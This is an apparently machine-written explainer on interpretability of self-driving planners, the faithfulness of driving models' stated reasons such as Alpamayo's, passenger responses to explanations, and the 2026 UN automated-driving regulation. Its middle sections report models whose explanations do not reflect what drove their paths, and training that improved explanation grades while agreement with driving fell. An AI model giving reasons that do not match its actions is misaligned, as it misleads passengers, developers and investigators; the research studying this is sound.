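The new method beats RISE in every comparison, but the tests are not very independent of it. The method searches for regions whose removal changes the path and whose presence restores it, which is almost the same thing that the deletion and insertion tests measure. EAGLE, a slower search, did slightly better on most scores but took an hour and three quarters per plan on UniAD.

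The maps also contained some information about danger, as plans that relied heavily on a few small regions or on one camera tended to be worse. A score built from these patterns separated plans that would hit a recorded obstacle from the rest with an AUROC of about 0.77, and it did about as well on held-out scenes. If engineers reviewed the tenth of plans with the highest scores for path error, they would find about 40 percent of the plans that strayed furthest from the human driver's path. These scores could save time in sorting recordings, but they rely on correlations and don't identify what was wrong with any plan.

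Masking can also work on objects instead of pixels, which avoids strange black patches. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes removing road users one by one from the input of the planner SparseDrive and measuring how much the plan changes. The researchers could not read off SparseDrive's attention weights because its software computes attention in a way that leaves no map to display.

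The researchers flagged 150 road users as spurious influences, meaning the planner had no good reason to react to them. In the example shown, they were outside the drivable area. Removing one changed the plan by 0.056 on average, compared with 0.041 for the 64 road users that the car did need to take into account. This looks like a serious fault, although the comparison is less striking if the researchers flagged road users partly because of their large influence. More than 3,000 other irrelevant road users had an average effect of only 0.005. Hiding the flagged road users from the planner barely changed its response to the relevant ones, which suggests that engineers can remove spurious influences without disrupting the ones the planner needs.

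### Training a network to have clearer maps

Developers can train a network so that its internal maps are easier to read, instead of explaining the network once it is finished. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* presents one such model, DTCP. It is based on an existing model, TCP, which drives with one front camera, and adds a term to the training that favors internal maps that respond to different parts of the image.

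DTCP drove better in the CARLA simulator. On one set of test routes, its driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for violations, rose from 53 to 62 out of 100. Red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. The researchers attribute the increase to stop markings painted on the road, which are visible only briefly to a faster car.

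It is less clear whether the heat maps became more informative. In one simulated town, the maps covered 30 percent of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights after the change, up from 9 percent before. But only about 2 percent of the highlighted area fell on those objects, both before and after. The highlighted area must therefore have grown, roughly threefold on these averages, which largely explains why the new maps cover more of those objects.

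The maps also come from EigenCam, which shows the dominant pattern of activity in the image-processing layers without using the steering output. In the reported results, clearer maps went together with fewer violations, but the new training changed both, so this doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Concepts inside the network

A heat map shows where something important was, but not what the network identified it as. Concept read-outs are meant to show this by translating the network's internal numbers into things people can name, such as detected objects, lane lines or a bird's-eye map of the road.

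Developers can make the network compute such concepts first and drive only from them. The concepts are then, by design, part of what causes the car's decisions, but the car may drive worse. Kim and Canny cite an early design by Chen and colleagues that passed everything through values such as lane curvature and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and lost at least 40 percent of its control accuracy. Developers can instead add the concepts as extra outputs, as Waymo has done, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) points out that these outputs do not identify the internal features the planner used.

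In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) looked for those features directly in two research models, GTRS and iPAD, which score many candidate paths and choose the best. They inserted a sparse autoencoder between the network's representation of the scene and its scoring of the paths. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a dense list of numbers as a combination of a few features. Their preferred version for GTRS has 256 features and allows at most 64 to be active at once.

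The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so the researchers identified each one by looking at the scenes that activated it most strongly. They found features for vehicles ahead, intersections and yellow markings at left turns. They also checked how each feature affected the scores. In one scene, the feature for left-turn markings was highly active but counted against the path the model chose, which went straight on. A list of the active concepts would not have shown this.

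The analysis found two probable faults. In GTRS, a feature for a vehicle close ahead influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. The researchers think the model had learned a shortcut, since cars often queue at lights. In iPAD, removing the rear camera's image did not change the features at all, so the model had apparently learned to ignore that camera. An engineer could act on either finding, for example by adding training scenes in which the rear view matters.

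They also tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. They switched off three features that seemed to worsen several scores and tested the model on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving.

| Measure (1 is best) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
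| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524, so the gain over the original model is smaller, about 0.07, though still substantial for switching off three features. But the researchers do not explain what the three features represent, so they changed the driving without being able to explain the old behaviour. The modified model is also more cautious and makes less progress. The researchers did not report the effect of switching off three other features, which would help to show whether they had found a specific fault or just one of many ways to make the model more cautious.

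### Use in debugging and in investigations

These tools are most useful to engineers, who can treat a heat map or a concept as a hint and test it by changing the input. A wrong hint wastes some time but does no further harm.

There is little published evidence that anyone uses these methods in real cars. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) reports that NVIDIA researchers ran a highlighting method on their test car's own computer, to improve the system and to build trust that it was responding to the right things. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) still described the car's driving network, PilotNet, as "a research software system". DTCP and the methods of Yang and colleagues and of Motzkus and Bernhard were all applied to research models on recorded or simulated driving. Robotaxi operators may well use similar tools internally, but they have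 little reason to publish their debugging methods. The objects that Waymo's model outputs are a kind of concept read-out in commercial use, but Waymo describes using them to check paths, not to find out what the planner relied on.

Yang and colleagues' method takes 21 minutes per plan, which is too slow to use in a moving car but fast enough for a crash investigator. If the car made ten plans a second, the method could analyse the last six seconds before a crash in less than a day. Getting the recorded images and the network from the company would be harder.

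A crash is hardest to explain when the car failed to act. Heat maps highlight evidence the network used, so they are poorly suited to showing evidence it missed. Motzkus and Bernhard encountered a version of this problem in GTRS, whose traffic-light score is highest when the scene has no traffic light and therefore nothing to highlight.

Masking can work better here. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian without braking, and an investigator edits her out of the recorded images and runs the network again. If the planned path stays the same, her presence had no effect on the plan. The network may have failed to detect her, or detected her and predicted that she would stay out of the way. If a reliable concept read-out showed that a feature for pedestrians was active at the time, it could help to distinguish the two. The investigator would still need the developer's training data and test records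 to find out why the network learned to respond that way.

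## Driving models that state their reasons in words

A heat map can help an engineer, but a passenger or a judge needs an explanation in words. Some driving models now generate one with every path they plan, for example "slow down for the cyclist merging from the right". The sentence is a good explanation only if it describes what produced the path. Most experiments testing this are from 2025 and 2026, and their results are mixed.

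### From annotated videos to LINGO

A year after their work on attention maps, Kim and Canny published *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) with three colleagues. They combined a network that controls a car with a second network that generates a sentence about what the car is doing. To train the second network, they created BDD-X, a collection of driving videos that people annotated with the car's actions and the reasons for them.

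The researchers wanted the second network's sentence to mention the evidence the controller had used, such as a green light that made it accelerate. They tried two ways of linking the networks. One gave both networks the same attention map, so that the sentence came from the image regions the controller had used. The other gave the second network its own map and penalized it during training when that map differed from the controller's. Either way, the two networks draw on similar parts of the image but may use them differently. For example, the controller might respond to a truck's brake lights while the sentence, generated from the same pixels, describes the truck as turning.

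Wayve trained LINGO-1, which it presented in 2023, on commentary that the drivers themselves spoke as they drove. LINGO-1 could describe a scene and answer questions about the driving, but it didn't control the car, so it had the same weakness as Video-LLaVA. LINGO-2, from 2024, is a single model that generates both the commentary and the car's path, and Wayve has tested it on public roads. This connects the commentary more closely to the driving decision, but a single model can still compute its words and its path largely separately.

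### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, gives an unusually full account of a model that generates a reason in words before it plans. The model has two main parts. Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained for robots and vehicles, takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and sometimes its route. It generates a reason of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). A smaller network, the action decoder, then generates the car's path.

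The decoder starts with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path at 64 moments, a tenth of a second apart. It improves them in a few steps:

new plan = current plan + δ × v(current plan, images and motion, reasoning)

Here v is the correction the decoder has learned to calculate, and δ is the step size. With δ = 0.2, the decoder turns the random values into a usable plan in five steps. A simple model of how a car moves then converts the plan's accelerations and curvatures into positions for the next six seconds.

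The reasoning is one of the inputs to v, so it can influence the path. However, the images are also inputs, and the decoder may generate the path from them alone. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) states that "the reasoning is correctly reflected in the trajectory generation afterwards", but the design doesn't guarantee this.

### Labeling the causes of human driving

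To teach the model to give reasons, NVIDIA labeled 700,000 video segments with what it calls a "chain of causation". In earlier datasets, it had found explanations that were too vague ("be cautious"), mentioned things that made no difference ("sunny weather"), or cited events that happened only after the driver had acted.

NVIDIA's labels therefore follow strict rules. Suppose a driver slows down for a pedestrian. The annotator marks a moment half a second before the car begins to slow and looks for causes only in the two seconds before that moment. The annotator then watches the six seconds after it to see what the driver did, and picks the decision from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed, such as yielding, and eight about steering, such as changing lanes. Finally, the annotator writes a sentence that links the decision to its causes and leaves out everything else. If the car has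 stopped behind another car at a red light, the annotator should preferably give the stopped car as the cause, because it is more immediate than the light.

NVIDIA wants people to check about a tenth of the labels, and uses language models such as GPT-5 to produce the rest. It also used GPT-5 to rate their quality, and these ratings matched human ones 92 percent of the time. In this evaluation, the structured labels described cause and effect more than twice as well as free-form text.

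Even a good label records only what an observer believes made the driver act. Observers can be wrong, and language models seem to be wrong often. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used a different language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to identify which objects in a scene were affecting the car. Human reviewers had to correct 46 percent of the results, mostly because the model had counted an irrelevant object as a cause. NVIDIA's rules may prevent some of these mistakes, but a model trained on such labels still learns to give reasons an observer would find plausible, which may not reflect how it made its decision.

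### Training the words and the path to agree

NVIDIA trains Alpamayo-R1 in three stages. The model first learns to output driving actions as well as text. It then learns to imitate the labeled reasons together with the recorded driving. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers for the same scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

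The reward has three parts:

- **Reasoning:** Another AI model compares the stated reason with the label and grades it from 0 to 5.
- **Consistency:** A program translates the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left". It gives 1 point if the stated reason matches them in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.
- **Path quality:** The path scores higher if it is smooth, avoids collisions and stays close to what the human driver did.

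NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Reasoning grade (0 to 5) | Consistency (0 to 1) | Average path error (m) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| + reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
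| + all rewards, including safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

The second row is the most worrying. When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for good reasoning, its explanations improved by almost half but matched its driving less often. A developer who checked only the text would have thought the model was becoming easier to understand.

The consistency reward corrected this, but it measures only whether the words and the path agree. Training can raise the score by changing either one to fit the other. If the words change, the model describes its plan better, which is useful, but the stated reason may still have played no part in choosing the plan.

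### What the reasoning adds to the driving

NVIDIA reports that reasoning also improves the driving. It compared three versions of the small model on difficult recorded scenes and measured how far the best of six planned paths was from the human driver's. The average error was 0.99 metres for a version that output only a path, 0.93 metres for one that also named its actions, and 0.87 metres for Alpamayo-R1, which also gave reasons. Alpamayo-R1's error was therefore about 12 percent lower than that of the path-only version, with about half the gain coming from naming the actions and half from adding the reasons.

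NVIDIA tested the model in 75 difficult simulated scenarios, in which the model's own decisions determine what happens next. The share in which the car left the road fell from 17 to 11 percent. NVIDIA also reports a 25 percent reduction in close encounters, from 4 to 3 percent of scenarios, or from three scenarios to about two. The error ranges overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters for which the car was at fault, the average distance driven between them hardly changed.

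Generating the text takes most of the computing time in NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. On a powerful workstation processor, Alpamayo-R1 needs 99 milliseconds to produce each plan, just within the 100 that NVIDIA considers acceptable. The text takes 70 of those milliseconds, and a version without it needs only 29. In the larger model that NVIDIA released openly, which has about 11 billion parameters, text generation takes 78.5 percent of the computing time, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). NVIDIA suggests that future versions could reason only in risky or ambiguous scenes. That would save time, but the car would give no reason for its routine decisions, including any that turned out badly.

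NVIDIA drove a test car with Alpamayo-R1 on city streets and reports that the car handled complex situations without human intervention, but doesn't give the distance driven. The company presents the open model mainly as a "teacher" from which developers can train smaller models for their own cars. A smaller model that learns only to copy the teacher's paths won't state reasons. The R1 model that Manalu and colleagues tested was trained only by imitation. Alpamayo-1.5, a newer version released in 2026, has the same architecture but was also trained with reinforcement learning.

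### Agreement is not causation

Suppose a car brakes at a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it and outputs "pedestrian ahead". The words fit the scene and the action, but at least three processes could have produced them. The car may brake at every crosswalk because the human drivers in its training data usually did, and add a suitable sentence. It may brake because its cameras detected the pedestrian, while the sentence has no effect on the braking. Or it may generate the sentence first and then brake because of it. Nobody can tell these processes apart just by watching the car, but they can be separated by changing the text or the images and checking whether the car still brakes.

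| Change | Brakes from habit | Brakes because of the image | Brakes because of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| Text edited to "road clear" | Brakes | Brakes | Drives on |
| Pedestrian edited out of the images | Brakes | Drives on | Drives on |

When a driving model gives "pedestrian ahead" as its reason for braking, the explanation is true only if the car braked because of the pedestrian in the image, whether or not the words affected the braking. A crash investigator would therefore learn more from removing the pedestrian from the image than from editing the text. Editing the text matters more to a developer who hopes that better reasoning will lead to better driving, because it tests whether the stated reasoning affects what the car does.

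### Models that plan without using their reasons

The strongest evidence for habit comes from Song and colleagues, who trained models with and without written reasoning, using about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving. Along with images, each model normally received a text giving the car's speed, recent positions and route. The researchers then removed or falsified one kind of information at a time. The scores are for three seconds of simulated driving, and higher is better.

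| What the model had | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, with reasoning | 92.4 |
| The same, without reasoning | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only | 92.5 |
| Everything, but with a contradictory decision in the reasoning | 92.2 |
| Everything, but with images of a contradictory scene | 92.3 |
| Images and reasoning, without motion or route | 79.2 |

The model drove as well without camera images as with them, because it had mostly learned to continue whatever the car was already doing. To confirm this, the researchers mirrored the record of the car's past movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and the planned path switched sides too. In every sample they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction, so the model might explain a left turn while planning a right one.

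Reinforcement learning did not fix the problem. A model trained this way seemed to improve, but it did very badly when the researchers removed the information about motion and route, so the training had apparently strengthened the shortcut.

These results partly reflect a weakness in the test, because scenes on which a blind model can score 92.5 are too easy to show how much reasoning, or even vision, helps. Continuing at the current speed for three seconds is usually right, but safety depends on the exceptions, such as when a person steps out from behind a van. The researchers also trained these models themselves, so the finding may not apply to a model like Alpamayo, which was trained on far more data.

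### Editing the reasons of finished models

Manalu and colleagues avoided that limitation by testing four models as their developers had released them. They let each model generate its reasoning, changed the text, and had the model calculate a path from the changed version. Their changes included turning "nudge left" into "nudge right", inserting a decision from another scene, and deleting the text.

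Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so the researchers also reworded each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the shift this caused. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The figures for AutoVLA and ORION come from a different set of scenes than those for the Alpamayo models.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene |
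|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| ORION | 7 | About 0 | 1 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7 | 15 | 2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | About 0 | 19 | 14 |

Removing the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. Replacing ORION's text with the opposite instruction had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 is the only one of the four models that responds consistently to the text's meaning. Yet deleting its reasoning changed the path no more than rewording it did, which suggests that the text normally repeats information the decoder already gets from the images.

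The paper describes the link between words and actions as weak, but it compares the effect of changing the text with that of blanking out the cameras, which is a harsh standard. Rewriting Alpamayo-1.5's stated decision moved the end of the path by about two metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. And if the images show a truck on the left and the text has been changed to "nudge left", a safe model should partly ignore the text. This experiment can't distinguish a model that never uses its words from one that rejects wrong ones.

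How often a model's path matched its words did not show how much the words influenced the path. AutoVLA usually moved to the side it had stated, although its path depended little on the text. Alpamayo-1.5's path depended on the text but ended on the stated side less than half the time. Its typical paths after stating "left" and "right" ended only a centimetre apart. The older Alpamayo-R1 did no better, ending on the stated side in 59 of 121 cases. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports the same contrast between ORION, whose words agree well with its driving but don't cause it, and Alpamayo-1.5, whose words agree poorly with its driving but do influence it. A developer who measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that ORION's stated reasons influence its driving more than Alpamayo-1.5's do.

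Chembu and colleagues found the opposite for Alpamayo-1.5. When they replaced its reasoning with texts that called for incompatible actions, the path didn't change. But they tested only one scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues used 349 driving events. Both results can be correct, since an average effect of this size is possible even if the text makes no difference in many scenes.

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the stated reasons were true by editing the images. They removed an object that the model had cited as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view, along with its shadow and reflections. They did this for more than 400 objects across three models. The new reasoning never cited the missing object, so the text depends on the scene. But the new path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan changed from a nudge to the right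 to a nudge to the left, while its path stayed about the same.

### Right answers with the wrong images

Developers often evaluate these models by asking them questions about a scene. The benchmark DriveBench, from *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), tests whether the answers depend on the images, using 17 settings that include clear images, damaged images and no images. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) reports that, in DriveBench's tests, models often gave plausible answers without using the images properly. In one set of questions about what a car was doing, the correct answer was "going straight" about 78.6 percent of the time, so a model that always gave that answer would score well without using the images.

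The questions in *CausalDriveBench* are harder because they ask what would change the car's behaviour. Suppose the car is driving through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and a van is parked on the right. The light is affecting the car now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping into the road, and the van is irrelevant. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions that require telling such cases apart. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 percent correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for guessing.

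The best model was a version of Cosmos-Reason, which is also the basis of Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo-1.5 scored only 36.9 percent. Training it to drive may have damaged its ability to answer questions about causes, but the researchers also counted any answer they could not parse as wrong, which can understate a model's ability.

Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with planning accuracy. UniDrive-VLA planned best but ranked seventh on the questions. A good path is therefore no evidence that a model can say what caused it. The comparison does not show that any one model's words are unconnected to its driving, because the models differ in many other ways.

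### Making the path depend on the words

Training can strengthen the link between a model's stated reasoning and its driving by rewarding that link directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes one such reward. After the model has planned a path, the training software calculates how probable that path is given the model's own reasoning, and again given reasoning for a different manoeuvre. The model earns a reward if the path is more probable with its own reasoning. A model that would have braked regardless of its reasoning could still earn NVIDIA's consistency reward, but this one requires the reasoning to affect the path's probability.

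However, the same reward doesn't check whether the reasoning is correct. A model could earn it by misreading the scene, stating the misreading and acting on it. The explanation would be faithful, which would help an investigator, but the car would be more dangerous than one that ignored its own bad reasoning.

This risk is real because the reasoning is often wrong. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) cites a finding that fewer than half of one driving model's texts matched the scene. It proposes a setting that controls how much Alpamayo's text influences the path the decoder calculates. Reducing that influence protects the car from bad reasoning, but it also makes the stated reason less relevant to what the car does. Another option is to check the text against the path during the drive, using a monitor like the one Yu and colleagues tested.

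### What explanations do to drivers and passengers

Explanations affect people whether or not they are faithful. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that could brake by itself. Just before it braked, some drivers heard what the car was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and others heard both or nothing.

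Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and they drove better with it. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings, so a company that chose messages by customer preference would not have chosen the safest ones. Because these people were still responsible for driving, the reason helped them decide what to do next. A robotaxi passenger doesn't have to drive and may need to hear less.

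For *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza and colleagues had 39 people ride in a driving simulator and hear explanations that were either vague or specific. When the car's perception made few errors, passengers felt safer with specific explanations. When it made more, specific explanations revealed the errors and made passengers more anxious. In a related 2023 paper, also with 39 people, the researchers found that specific explanations affected passengers' wish to take control, while vague ones did not.

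The passengers' anxiety was reasonable because the explanations gave them true information about the car. Trust is accurate when it rises and falls with how well the car drives, so a message that worries people about a real weakness makes their trust more accurate. An operator may still prefer vague messages because anxious customers are bad for business.

Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives with explanations that were either accurate or contained errors. The driving was identical in every case, but people rated it as worse when the explanations were wrong. They were also less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanations. The effect was greater when the errors were more severe or could have led to more harm.

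*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports that average comfort, on a scale up to 10, was 4.6 with accurate explanations, 3.5 with small errors and 2.7 with large ones. Participants also chose whether they would rely on the car. If their answers were recorded as 1 for no and 10 for yes, the averages mean that about 29 percent would have relied on it after accurate explanations, 16 percent after small errors and 7 percent after large ones.

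Whether the lower trust was a mistake depends on where the explanations come from, which passengers can't tell. If a separate model generates them, as LINGO-1 did, a wrong explanation reveals little about how well the car drives, and passengers who lose confidence in the car are reacting to a fault in a different system. If the explanations and the car's path are based on the same perception, a wrong explanation may be the only warning passengers get.

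Good explanations can also create too much trust. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe research in which adding written explanations to highlighted objects increased people's trust. The added trust is a benefit only if the explanations are faithful. A car might brake at every crosswalk, whether or not anyone is crossing. A passenger who has heard "pedestrian ahead" twenty times, each time with a pedestrian in front of the car, will expect it to brake for people anywhere, but it may not brake for someone who crosses in the middle of a block.

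## The UN regulation of 2026: safety case, monitoring in service and a data recorder

A passenger can't check whether "pedestrian ahead" was the real reason a car braked, and an investigator can try only with a record of what the car detected and did. Until 2026, UN vehicle rules required such records only for narrower systems, such as automated lane keeping. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes technical rules for cars, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADS). Both require a manufacturer to argue before release that its ADS is safe, to monitor the system in service, and to fit a recorder, called the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD).

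Much of the public detail comes from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes and summarizes the forum's documents. Its summaries cover drafts, late corrections and guidance, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

### Two treaties, two start dates

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty. An authority in one member country examines and approves a type of vehicle before sale, and the other members that apply the regulation recognize the approval. The regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

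GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that at a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether authorities that only recognize an approval must also meet the regulation's competence requirements. Britain's delegate answered that only the authority granting the approval must meet them. A country may therefore admit cars based on a safety argument that none of its own officials has the expertise to judge.

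The GTR belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China, neither of which has joined the 1958 treaty. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a GTR is established once the forum has voted for it. Each member should then start putting all or part of it into national law, and a member that decides it cannot do so explains why to the forum in writing. The GTR therefore has no date from which it binds carmakers everywhere.

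The formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives members of the 1958 treaty six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. A member can also accept the regulation but give notice that it won't start applying it on that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead predicted that the rules would enter into force about a month after its publication.

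The official guidance on interpreting the rules will arrive even later. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the first authorities to receive an application may have to work from a draft.

### An audit of the company, then an argument about the car

The manufacturer's first duty is to run a safety management system, the processes by which a company finds and deals with risks throughout the life of its ADS. UN News reports that these systems must be audited. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a gap that an audit would presumably have found.

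Subtler failings are harder to audit, and some of the draft guidance has become less demanding. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal in July 2026 replaced a passage about "effective communication channels" with one about the existence of such channels. Another replaced the expectation that staff actively develop their competence with an expectation that training plans exist. Cruise had communication channels, and news of the dragging appeared in one of them hours before the company filed a crash report that omitted it.

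The manufacturer must also test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its testing tools are credible. The results go into the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A fixed test would be easier to enforce, but a manufacturer can tune a car to a known test, and no list of tests covers everything that happens in traffic.

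Suppose an operator has to argue that its cars are safe around school buses. (The example is invented, but it draws on Waymo's failures in Austin.) Its main claim is that the cars do not pass a bus while children are getting on or off, and it might support this with four smaller claims:

- **Recognition:** The car recognizes a school bus and its signals. The evidence is a set of detection tests in rain, in low sun and from the far side of a wide road.
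- **Waiting:** Once stopped, the car stays until the stop arms fold back. The evidence is a set of track and simulator runs in which other vehicles drive past the bus.
- **Remote assistance:** A remote agent's mistake cannot release the car. The evidence is a set of trials with deliberately wrong answers.
- **Monitoring:** If cars start passing buses, the operator notices before a school district does. The evidence is a check of its monitoring against known violations.

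A safety case without the third claim could look complete and still not cover the failure on East Oltorf Street. The second claim may have been true of Waymo's cars until the August 2025 software update. In comments to NHTSA on the draft, Consumer Reports (2026) welcomes the requirement to keep both the management system and the safety case, because safety claims have to remain valid as the software changes.

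Industry standards help a company decide what its argument should cover. UL 4600 sets out the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product should address. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data used to train it. An assessor can use these standards to find gaps in the argument. Following them shows that a company has considered a hazard, but not that it has dealt with it correctly.

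Some of the evidence may already be public. Waymo's published tests against a model human driver could support a claim that its cars respond quickly enough, but they would not be evidence that the cars stop for buses.

Consumer Reports worries that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a manufacturer's unreviewed statement about itself. It is mainly concerned about the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under Regulation No. 185, an authority has to assess the safety case, but it may not always know how. According to a British paper of September 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, some of the regulation's requirements have no instructions for assessing them.

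### A competent and careful driver

An ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept, not a measured average. Under the guidance, the manufacturer has to explain how it applies the concept, allowing for differences between countries. It can compare the car with a reference driver, judge the car's behaviour directly, or do both. The guidance favours none of these approaches.

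The choice of method can decide whether a car passes. In the Santa Monica collision, Waymo's car did better than a reference driver, but an assessor who looked at behaviour might ask whether a careful driver would have been going as fast. Both methods fit the guidance, so a manufacturer allowed to choose between them has a reason to prefer the one its car passes.

Consumer Reports therefore wants objective criteria for measuring equivalence with a human driver. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that being safer than a human driver isn't a sufficient standard, even if someone can measure it. A fair human baseline is hard to construct, and a fleet can lower total risk while shifting some of it onto particular people. For example, a robotaxi service might injure fewer people overall but more pedestrians.

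The drafters have also not decided whether animals count as other road users. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including them in the definition. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether including animals would require a car to respond to insects, and the drafters put off the decision.

### Reports from the road

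After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report to the authorities. According to Consumer Reports, the draft includes three kinds of report: a prompt notification of critical occurrences, a short-term report on significant and critical events, and a periodic report on broader trends.

The reports cover more than crashes. Draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs includes deviations, degradations and performance limitations that affect the driving and present an unreasonable risk. A series of illegal school bus passes would probably count, although NHTSA's order does not cover them. The manufacturer would still have to recognize the pattern. The same proposal would delete references to an identified reduction in safety margins, even though a regulator would want to know about such a reduction before anyone gets hurt.

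Another reportable problem is failing to reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for the stable stopped state. The drafters considered cases in which the car stops in a bad place and another vehicle hits it, but left these for the next phase of work.

Regulators also need enough context to interpret a report. Consumer Reports asks NHTSA to require operators to state whether the ADS was outside its operational design domain, whether an important system had failed, and whether remote staff were involved. It also wants them to report the miles driven. In its January 2026 survey, 89 percent of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardize safety.

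### Fourteen seconds of images

The DSSAD records two kinds of data, the first of which is a list of events with the time of each. These events include the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a request for the human to take over, a collision and a severe system failure, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025) by Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on the recorder. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* says the recorder also logs when the ADS switches on or off and when it leaves its operational design domain.

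Some events trigger the second kind of recording, a time series that covers the moments around the event and includes the vehicle's motion and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in February 2026 the group drafting the recorder's requirements also agreed on how to define the objects the ADS had detected. An ordinary event data recorder has no field for detected objects, and it may not start recording when a car hits a pedestrian, because the impact can be too light to trigger it.

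The draft listed images but left blank whether they were required. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a correction of April 2026 made them mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The table applies this window to earlier incidents, taking the impact as the trigger.

| Incident | What happened | Seconds from impact | In the images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Uber's car first detects Elaine Herzberg | −5.6 | Yes |
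| San Francisco, 2023 | Cruise's car first detects the woman | −38.3 | No |
| San Francisco, 2023 | The Nissan hits her | −2.9 | Yes |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Cruise's car stops, then moves off | +1.8 | Yes |
| San Francisco, 2023 | The dragging ends | About +5 | Yes |
| Austin, January 2026 | Waymo's car passes a school bus | No impact | Probably not |

The end time of the dragging is a rough estimate that assumes the car's average speed was half its top speed of 7.7 mph. Cruise's first video was also 14 seconds long, but it ended before the car moved off. If regulation fixes the window, a company cannot choose where its clip ends.

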